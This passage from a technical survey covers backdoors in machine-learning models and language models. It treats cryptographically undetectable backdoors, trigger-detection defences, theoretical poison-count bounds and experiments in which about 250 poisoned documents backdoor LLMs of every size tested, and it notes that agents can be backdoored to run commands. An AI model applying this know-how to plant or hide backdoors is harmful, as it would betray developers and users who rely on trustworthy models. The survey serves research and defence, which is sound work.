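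The defender in the proof also never uses the poisoned model. A defender who has the model needs only one known trigger to reveal a payload such as a fixed sentence. The defender can then classify any input by running the model on it in isolation and checking the output for that sentence. This works however the attacker planted the backdoor, but it fails when the payload looks like a normal output, such as a loan approval that should have been a refusal.

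### Backdoors that bypass the labels

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who controls more than the data. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give two constructions for such a backdoor.

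One construction adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so ordinary tests will not detect the backdoor. Someone who watches the attacker use the backdoor many times still cannot apply it to a new input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove both results by assuming, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions).

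The construction leaves the signature check visible in the weights, so someone who reads them might notice it and might even extract the public rule for checking signatures, but could not use that rule to forge a signature.

The other construction withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer, in which neuron i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

and training adjusts only the output weights. The vectors gᵢ are supposed to be random. The attacker draws them from a different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector s to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every neuron's output changes sign, and so does the network's decision. The attacker otherwise follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

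Telling these vectors from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. Even a defender who has the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. But anyone who sees a single input both before and after the attacker's change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, and then use it.

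Each construction therefore lacks a property that the other has. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether natural training procedures allow a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy. Their second method also depends on a kind of network few developers use. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research problems from the Alignment Project, which funds AI alignment and control research, includes the problem of finding a more general method that does not need the periodic cosine.

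Neither construction contradicts Kaneko's theorem, because the attacker changes the model directly in the first and the random numbers in the second. If an attacker could efficiently compute the doctored random numbers from labelled examples, the whole procedure would again be a learner for the trigger rule.

Later work extends these ideas to more practical networks. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer. They wanted a backdoor for which a defender could not find a triggering input, even with white-box access. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, combined signatures with program obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. The method applies to arbitrary networks, but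 obfuscation with such strong guarantees is still too slow for practical use.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, insert a backdoor by altering the last layers of a trained image classifier, without using obfuscation. They base the difficulty of detecting it on Sparse PCA, the statistical problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors is pure noise or varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this if the extra variation is small enough.

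Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a reference, which is the clean model with random noise added to the weights that the backdoor alters. The reference has no backdoor, because on almost all inputs the noise is too weak to change the model's decision. Any efficient detector that reliably distinguished the two would also solve Sparse PCA. The guarantee holds in the limit of very wide layers, where a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero. How fast it shrinks is unknown, so the guarantee is weaker than the usual standard in cryptography.

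Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three image datasets. These are the results for the smallest and the largest loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for the same two architectures on traffic signs:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
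| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |

The success rates on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. On average, they flagged backdoored models 12 percentage points more often than reference models, while a perfect detector would have a gap of 100 points.

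The losses in accuracy show how far these networks are from the theorem's limit. The noise alone changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but the full attack lowered ResNet18's accuracy by 7 to 9 points on each dataset. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell a backdoored network from one with only the noise by using an ordinary test set, without solving Sparse PCA. The vision transformer's drop on CIFAR-10 was too small for this to work. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate of ResNet18 on traffic signs to 21.9%, but left two of the three CIFAR-10 networks at 99% or more.

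### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Even if nobody can tell from the weights whether a model has a backdoor, a defender may still be able to judge whether each input contains a trigger as it comes in. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game covers payloads that look like normal outputs, since its functions return only 0 or 1.

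The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from some class of functions. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. Finally, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which. The defender can read the function's full description, and the attacker may construct f* in any way, including by editing weights.

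The trigger has to be random because the defender would otherwise have no basis for telling the original function from the backdoored one. An attacker free to choose the trigger could take two equally natural functions that differ at one input and toss a coin to decide which to call the original. Assuming a random trigger limits how far the results apply in practice, where attackers choose their own.

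A defender with unlimited computing time can win by relearning the function. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D, labels them with the function it received, and learns a new function from these examples. Because f and f* differ so rarely, the chance that the sample includes an input on which they disagree is at most about one in five. Otherwise, the labels all match the original function, and the new function probably gives the original answer at x*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the answers at x*, and reports a backdoor if the result differs from the received function's answer.

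How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A more flexible class has a larger d and takes more examples to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible chance of losing is proportional to d·ε, up to a maximum of one half. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 examples, and their proof gives a roughly 1.5% chance of losing. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the defence would be reliable only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

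The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, and the defence runs in polynomial time if ε is small enough. Unlike Kaneko's theorem, this defence doesn't need labelled triggers, and the defender labels its examples with the suspect model itself. But the defender must be able to relearn the model's entire ordinary function, which for a large language model would mean something close to training it again.

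For general programs, obfuscation defeats every efficient defender. Christiano and colleagues consider all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of simple logic gates. The attacker creates the original function by obfuscating a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. To create the backdoored version, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which computes the pseudorandom function everywhere except at the trigger x* and reveals nothing about its value there. The attacker then writes the opposite answer for x* into the circuit and obfuscates the result.

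The proof uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key but stores the correct answer for x*. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored answer. The correct answer looks like a random bit to an efficient defender with only the punctured key, so the defender cannot tell these two circuits apart either. The original and backdoored functions differ at only one of 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the input length, and no efficient defender can distinguish them noticeably better than by guessing. A defender who obtained the original key could compute the correct answer and easily tell them apart. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

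Decision trees can be defended faster than they can be learned. A decision tree checks one yes/no feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to look at the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches, and flag the input if the leaf is too deep.

Random inputs reach a given leaf at depth t with probability 2^(−t). Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth t in the original tree and at depth t* in the backdoored one. All inputs that reach both leaves get different answers from the two trees, and these make up at least 2^(−t−t*) of all inputs. This share cannot exceed ε, so

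t + t* ≥ log₂(1/ε).

If both trees have 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the trigger's depths in the two trees add up to at least 40. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger is a random input, so its leaf is almost certainly less than 20 deep in the original tree and must then be more than 20 deep in the backdoored tree. If an alarm flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more in the backdoored tree, the chance of missing the trigger and the chance of flagging a random clean input are each at most about 0.1%.

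This check takes one run of the tree and no examples, while any learning algorithm needs many examples. An efficient algorithm can still learn decision trees if it can choose inputs and see the tree's outputs, as a defender who has the tree can. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples alone.

Similar checks do not carry over easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe two Boolean formulas that disagree on exactly one input. Looking for unusual combinations of signals at individual gates does not reveal that input, because every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare condition visible, which suggests that a defender may have to simplify a function before inspecting it.

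Christiano and colleagues also construct a class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. It consists of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function. They regard the example as contrived, and *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls the search for a natural one a central theoretical challenge. One candidate is the class of circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with input length. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a defender can protect them.

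## What theory says about how much poison is needed

An attacker who adds a fixed number of documents to a web corpus controls a smaller share of it as the corpus grows. Larger training sets therefore protect against this attacker if a backdoor requires a certain fraction of the training data, but not if it requires only a fixed number of poisoned documents. Theory supports either answer, depending on how much the clean examples interfere with the trigger. Most results concern fixed triggers, such as a patch on an image, which don't pose the learning difficulties that parities do.

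### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies when a learner can learn a backdoor at all. It assumes that the rules the learner can choose from include one, h*, that gives every clean input its correct yes/no label. As in *BadNets*, the attacker applies a fixed trigger to inputs of one class and gives them the label of the other. The trigger must not change an input's true label. The learner then chooses a rule that makes the fewest errors on the whole training set.

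The memorization capacity of such a problem is the largest number k of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the learner can label in any way without changing its behaviour on clean data. For each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, the hypothesis class must contain a rule that assigns those labels and agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. For backdoors, each set consists of the inputs that one trigger produces from the class under attack. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1. With a capacity of k, the attacker can install k triggers at once.

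A linear classifier has spare capacity if the clean data leave some features unused. Suppose ten pixels are dark, coded as 0, in every clean image. The classifier can give these pixels any weights without changing its predictions on clean images, so it can learn to respond to a bright pixel in any of the ten positions. In general, if clean inputs with d features occupy only s dimensions, this spare capacity is at least d − s. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. If d is much larger than s and the two classes are well separated, a random direction lies mostly outside those s dimensions and works as a trigger.

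Some problems have no spare capacity. Suppose the clean inputs are spread over a whole disc, and the learner chooses among straight lines through its centre, one of which (h*) separates the two classes correctly. Any other line through the centre mislabels two wedges of the disc. Clean points fall in both wedges, so no other line agrees with h* with probability 1, and the memorization capacity is 0. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions. Their result rules out attacks that work however many clean examples the learner has. With a small sample, a thin wedge might still contain no clean points, and the learner could then tilt its line slightly to fit a poisoned example.

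Clean data that cover every possible input do not protect a learner that is more flexible than the task requires. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label changes s times along this interval, and the learner's rules allow up to d changes. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because the learner can single out a point with two extra label changes, and any single point has probability zero in the clean data.

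If the capacity is at least 1, the attacker can succeed with a number of poisoned examples on the order of

(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where VC is the VC dimension of the learner's class, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload may fail to appear, and δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. The learner finds a rule with no training errors, so the rule fits every poisoned example, and a rule that fits enough random poisoned examples probably works on fresh ones too. The poison fraction can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean data grow.

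The count may still be large. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 20,000 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. The VC dimension of a large neural network is far higher. But the formula gives a sufficient number, and an attack may work with far fewer examples.

The result also assumes a learner that always finds an error-free rule if one exists. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to do so, and a limit on the weights can remove the spare capacity. Manoj and Blum show that a weight limit has this effect for linear classifiers when the trigger is no longer than the margin, the distance between clean inputs and the decision boundary. With a suitable limit, the classifier cannot fit a sufficiently large poisoned training set with the required margin.

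### A bound that weakens as the fraction falls

Wang and colleagues allow the learner to make errors. In their model, each training input has probability π of being poisoned, which means that the attacker shifts it by a fixed vector and labels it 0. The learner estimates the probability that an input has the label 1. If the loss is the absolute difference between the estimated and the correct probability, their upper bounds become

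average error on clean inputs ≤ (r + h) / (1 − π)

average error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + h) / π.

Here r is the average error over the poisoned training distribution, and h is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre, measured along the trigger's direction. The bounds apply if the trigger is long enough relative to its component along the line between the two class centres.

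The bound divides by π because a low average error can hide a high error on a small group. Suppose the average error is 0.1% and h is negligible. If 1% of the inputs are poisoned, all the error could fall on them, making their average error 10%. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, it could be 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. With a single poisoned example among n, the bound multiplies the average error by n. The attack may still work at small fractions, but low average error is not enough to prove that it does. Manoj and Blum avoid this problem by assuming a learner that makes no training errors.

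Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which depend on how often the trigger moves an input to the centre of the other class, where it looks like an ordinary member. If this happens often, clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, and no amount of training data makes the error on triggered inputs vanish.

For normally distributed inputs and a fixed poison fraction, the best trigger points in the direction in which clean inputs vary least. The trigger's length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, for the error on triggered inputs to fall as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs. Going from one million to 20 million examples therefore requires a trigger only about 10% longer. If clean inputs do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works.

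In a simulation with 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned, the error on triggered inputs was lowest for triggers at right angles to the line between the class centres. This was also the direction of least variation. The result for unused directions extends to generative models. Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on the ten digit classes plus an invented eleventh class, whose images were sevens with a square patch. It generated these images when given the new class and still generated ordinary digits otherwise.

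These results on trigger length all assume a fixed poison fraction. Wang and colleagues left open the question of when a backdoor can succeed as the fraction goes to zero, and they conjectured that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. Their example is a classifier that takes a majority vote among the k training examples nearest to an input. If the poisoned examples lie far from the clean ones, slightly more than k/2 of them are enough to control the vote on a triggered input, whatever the size of the training set. If the developer raises k as the dataset grows, the attacker needs more poisoned examples too.

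### One poisoned example

A single poisoned example can plant a backdoor if it is extreme enough. Earlier proofs of this assumed an attacker who knew all the other training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows much less: the number n of training examples, the maximum length R of a clean input vector, the model's design, its output range (−B to B), and the training method with its settings.

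For a linear classifier with weights f and labels of ±1, they use the loss

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·(f·x)).

The first term penalizes large weights, and C sets how much the training examples count relative to this penalty. An example adds to the loss only when y·(f·x) is below 1. At the minimum, f equals C times the sum of y·x over the examples that still add to the loss.

The attacker picks a random direction u and adds one example of length r along u, labeled +1. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most inputs. If τ bounds the cosine of the angle between u and every clean example, then each clean example can shift f in the direction opposite u by at most C·τ·R.

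If the model had not yet fitted the poisoned example, that example would pull f towards u by C·r. The component of f along u would then be at least C(r − nτR), and the model's output on the poisoned example would be at least C·r(r − nτR). If this number is above 1, the assumption contradicts itself, so the trained model must have fitted the example. Solving for r gives

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

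To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B copies of the poisoned vector to an input. The clean part contributes at least −B to the output and the trigger at least +B, so the model returns the attacker's label.

The attacker can keep the number of poisoned examples at one by making that example longer as the dataset grows, since its required length r is roughly nτR for large n. The proof covers the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison as strongly as possible. Peinemann and colleagues trained on about 2,000 emails from one of the datasets, Spambase, which has 57 features per email. For a 99% probability of success, the formula requires a poisoned example about 1,100 times as long as the longest clean one, but in the experiment an example no longer than the longest clean one was enough.

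If the attacker knows an unused direction, then τ = 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. In this case, a poisoned linear model also makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model.

Even when no clean example uses the trigger's direction, the required length of the poisoned example depends on how the loss is scaled relative to the weight penalty. Peinemann and colleagues sum the losses of all examples, so adding clean data does not reduce how much the poisoned example counts. If a developer instead averages the loss over the n examples and keeps the penalty fixed, C is proportional to 1/n, and the required length grows in proportion to √n. With 20 times as much data, the attacker would need an example about 4.5 times as long.

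The theorem for ReLU networks requires stronger assumptions. The network has random initial weights and no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's sum. Its layers must be very wide, training takes infinitely small steps, and the weights must stay close to their initial values, as in lazy training. Under these conditions, a long enough poisoned example x_p eventually gets an output close to its label.

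The attacker then relies on a property of ReLU networks without bias terms: if the input is c times as long, the output is c times as large, for any positive c. Hence

F(x + c·x_p) = c · F(x_p + x/c).

For large c, the clean input x barely affects the term on the right. If the output is at least q on x_p and changes by at most L per unit of distance near x_p, the result is at least c·q − L·R, which is positive once c exceeds L·R/q. The trigger works by overwhelming the rest of the input, so the proof gives no reason to expect a faint trigger to work.

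Peinemann and colleagues tested one-poison attacks on seven datasets with about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples. In classification, the models gave every test input with the trigger the attacker's label, while accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger at test time was about four times as long. They did not study whether a defender could detect the poisoned example or the trigger.

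### Trigger strength and poison fraction

A real attacker may be unable to make an input thousands of times as strong as a clean one. Seddik and Seddik therefore calculate how strong a trigger must be at a given poison fraction. They compare a linear classifier, which stands in for lazy training, with the quadratic neuron

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The neuron adds a squared feature in the direction u, and training sets its coefficient β. The sign of the output gives the predicted class, +1 or −1.

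The clean data form a Gaussian mixture of two normally distributed clouds of points, one for each class, with equal spread and opposite centres. The attacker takes a fraction π of the +1 class, moves each input a distance α in the trigger's direction and relabels it −1. The classes are equally common, so the poison makes up π/2 of the training set, and the factor of 1/2 does not affect how the required strength scales. S is the distance from the midpoint to each class centre and A is the length of the trigger shift, both in units of the noise. In these units, the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the class centres, so it does not change a clean model's output.

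Along the trigger's direction, clean inputs average 0 and poisoned ones average A. As described earlier, training tilts the linear classifier towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πA, so a triggered input at position A lowers the output by an amount proportional to πA². To flip the decision, this amount must exceed the distance by which an ordinary +1 input clears the threshold, and that distance does not depend on π. So πA² must reach a fixed value, which gives

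α ∝ π^(−1/2).

The quadratic neuron can aim its squared feature at the trigger. The square of the position averages 1 on clean inputs and about A² on poisoned ones, so its covariance with the label, and with it β, is proportional to −πA². On a triggered input, β multiplies a squared position of about A², which lowers the output by an amount proportional to πA⁴. Now πA⁴ must reach a fixed value, so

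α ∝ π^(−1/4).

As the model comes to fit the poisoned examples, further increases in strength have less effect. In the limit of little poison and a strong trigger, the attack success rates are

linear: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA²/(πA² + 2))

quadratic: Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For S = 1.5, which corresponds to 93% clean accuracy, a 90% attack success rate requires these values of A:

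| π | Linear classifier | Quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

The advantage of feature learning is about fourfold at π = 1% and thirteenfold at 0.01%.

In both cases the attack success rate has a ceiling of Φ((1 + S²)/S) as π approaches zero. Least squares moves the average output on triggered inputs only as far as their label, −1, so noise along the line between the class centres still pushes some outputs above zero, however strong the trigger is. For S = 1.5 the ceiling is 98.5%. It never falls below 97.7%, because (1 + S²)/S is always at least 2, so it offers a defender little protection.

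Clean accuracy hardly changes because the largest effects on the two classes cancel. At S = 1.5 and π = 1%, accuracy falls by about 0.3 percentage points on the attacked class and rises by as much on the other. A defender who measured the classes separately might see this shift, but only with a large test set and a reliable clean model for comparison.

The strength A equals α times √(v·Σ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of the noise. By this formula, a trigger needs the least poison when it lies in a direction where clean inputs vary little, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their discussion, but their formula does not support it.

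The derivation assumes that u points exactly at the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with the other weights, its overlap with the trigger's direction was 95% of the maximum for A = 4 and 64% for A = 16. The π^(−1/4) law still holds if the overlap exceeds about π^(1/4), which is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%. A random, frozen direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of 3%, so lazy training gets almost no benefit from the squared feature.

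### The fits to image data

Seddik and Seddik compared their formulas with simulations based on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They varied π from 1% to 36%, found the trigger strength that gave a 60% or 90% attack success rate, and fitted a power law to the results. The exponents were close to −1/4 for the quadratic neuron and −1/2 for the linear model for all three pairs.

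Seddik and Seddik produced the measured points by estimating the averages and covariances of each pair of classes, then drawing 10,000 artificial examples from a Gaussian mixture with those values. The agreement confirms the formulas when their main assumption holds, but it does not test that assumption on the images themselves. They also report that a neural network needed a weaker trigger with feature learning than with lazy training at every poison fraction they tried.

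At π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack success rates and clean accuracies were:

| Dataset | Success, feature learning | Success, lazy | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Clean accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The theory predicts nearly equal clean accuracy for the two models, yet on MNIST they differ by 12 percentage points. The models must therefore differ in something besides the trigger detector, which may explain part of the gap in attack success. On purely synthetic data, where both models had a clean accuracy of 0.93, the attack success rate at α = 1 was 0.08 for both. At α = 5 it was 0.70 with feature learning and 0.33 without. In this fairer comparison, attack success is still higher with feature learning, but by much less than on MNIST.

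### A fixed count in a growing corpus

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the nearly constant poison counts measured in language models. The trigger strength needed still grows with corpus size, but more slowly with feature learning than with lazy training. If the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the poison fraction falls by a factor of about 20. To keep the same success rate, the trigger must then become 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times as strong with feature learning, or 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times as strong with lazy training.

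The mismatch is clearer if the trigger stays the same. Success in this model depends only on the poisoned fraction π and the trigger strength A, so if A is fixed, the attacker must keep π constant. A dataset 20 times larger then requires 20 times as many poisoned examples, with or without feature learning. An attacker who uses a fixed phrase as the trigger has no obvious way to double its strength instead.

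The model cannot produce a constant count because clean inputs always vary in the trigger's direction. A weight in that direction adds noise to the output on every clean example, so more clean examples increase the penalty for a large weight. If the clean inputs did not vary in that direction, A would be infinite for any visible trigger, and any positive poison fraction would be enough. This agrees with the other theories' results for unused directions.

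### A toy calculation

A toy calculation, not taken from any of these papers, separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. Each example has 1,000 features, and in clean examples each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One feature is the trigger, which is +1 in every poisoned example, while the others remain random. The learner sums each feature's values over all examples with the target output and picks the feature with the highest total.

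If the target output never occurs in clean data, only poisoned examples contribute to the totals. After k poisoned examples, the trigger's total is k. Another feature ties with it only if that feature is +1 in all k examples, which has probability 2^(−k). After 10 poisoned examples, about one other feature still ties on average, and after 17 the chance of any tie is below 1%. So about 10 poisoned examples nearly single out the trigger, regardless of how many clean examples the corpus contains.

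Now suppose that 10% of n clean examples also have the target output. Each irrelevant feature's total is then a sum of about 0.1·n random signs, with a standard deviation of √(0.1·n). The largest of 1,000 such totals is around √(2·ln 1,000) ≈ 3.7 standard deviations above zero. For the trigger to stand out, its count must exceed about

√(2 × n × 0.1 × ln 1,000).

The required number of poisoned examples is about 1,200 for a million clean examples and 5,300 for 20 million. The count grows 4.5-fold, while the required fraction falls from 0.12% to 0.026%.

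The noise comes from features that are present in half of all clean examples, which few attackers would choose as triggers. Suppose instead that the features are 1,000 rare words, each of which occurs k times in the corpus, and that the learner searches for a word that always appears with the target output. A non-trigger word meets this condition by chance with probability 0.1^k. With k = 5, the chance that any of the 1,000 words does so is about 1%. The attacker therefore needs about five poisoned examples, regardless of the number of clean examples without the trigger. With a million such words, eight poisoned examples keep the chance at about 1%.

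A different limit applies if clean examples contain the trigger, usually with another output. For the payload to be the more likely output, the attacker needs about 0.8 poisoned examples for each clean one with the trigger, by the earlier calculation for a target that occurs 10% of the time. The required counts are:

| Trigger and target in the clean data | 1 million clean examples | 20 million clean examples |
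|---|---|---|
| Trigger in half of examples, target in none | 10 | 10 |
| Trigger in half of examples, target in 10% | 1,200 | 5,300 |
| Trigger in none, target in 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Trigger in 0.01% of examples, target in 10% | 80 | 1,600 |

The first three rows give the count needed to identify the trigger, and the last gives the count needed to make the payload the more likely output. A phrase can move from the third row towards the last as the corpus grows. For example, a phrase that occurs in one of every five million documents will probably be absent from a corpus of one million but occur about four times in a corpus of 20 million.

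## How many poisoned documents language models need

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest test until then of whether planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their fraction of the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size.

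### The 72 models

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues followed this rule for models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and training set, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the text, and ran each setup with three random seeds.

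Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short string that ordinary text would hardly ever contain, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A payload such as obeying harmful requests can be measured only after a developer has taught the model to refuse them.

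To test the attack, they had each model continue 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity expresses how hard each token is to predict as a number of equally likely choices, so it is low for coherent text and very high for random tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded above that level. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at the end of training for all model sizes. Since the measure is an average over prompts, it does not show the share of prompts on which the attack worked.

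The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, their share of the training set was:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, especially with 500 documents. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, two models halfway through training had seen the same number of them but very different amounts of clean text.

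With only three document counts tested, the "near-constant" requirement could still grow somewhat with the training set. The smallest model needed more than 100 documents and the largest needed at most 250, so the requirement grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the training set grew 22-fold. This rules out growth with the square root of the training set size, as in one case of the earlier toy calculation, which would have been 4.7-fold. The final results alone cannot exclude growth with the fourth root, which would have been 2.2-fold. Even at that rate, a corpus a thousand times larger would require less than six times as many documents.

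### From gibberish to a real attack

Producing gibberish after a rare string is about the simplest payload, and it would do little damage beyond making the model useless on those inputs. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking data. The largest model in the experiment was much smaller than frontier models.

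There is already some evidence that harder payloads need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens to make a software agent run a fixed command. After all later training, the command appeared in response to only 1.4% of triggered prompts.

An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents had in the largest run. But most pretraining text comes from other parts of the web, and developers discard much of what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines text that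 outsiders can post through public discussion interfaces on other people's web pages. It presents a method for estimating how much of that text would survive web crawling and data curation, and concludes that this route is feasible. Only documents that reach the model count, so an attacker who loses nine out of ten to filtering would have to post 2,500 to deliver 250.

### Ratio, order and density

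Souly and colleagues ran smaller pretraining experiments with a second payload, which made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, so they could load the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and continue under nearly the original conditions. In the poisoned examples, a three-word trigger appeared at a random position and a German translation replaced the next 300 tokens.

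Poison fractions ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs of 300 further training steps. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever the fraction. The formula fitted to these runs does not include dataset size.

Souly and colleagues made 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a poisoned batch malicious, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing had little effect, but denser batches required more poisoned examples in total. They suggest this is because the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples contribute to a hundred steps if they are spread over a hundred batches, but to only one step if they are all in the same batch.

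An extreme version of the experiment used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. The backdoor was strong after four such batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. An attacker who scatters documents on the web would be unlikely to produce such dense batches, so their inefficiency offers the developer little protection.

In the same experiment, Souly and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to poison after it has seen more clean text. They started from checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training steps and used the same small step size for all three. Four poisoned batches were enough to poison the model each time. With the original step sizes, the number was roughly the same, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint.

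### Fine-tuning

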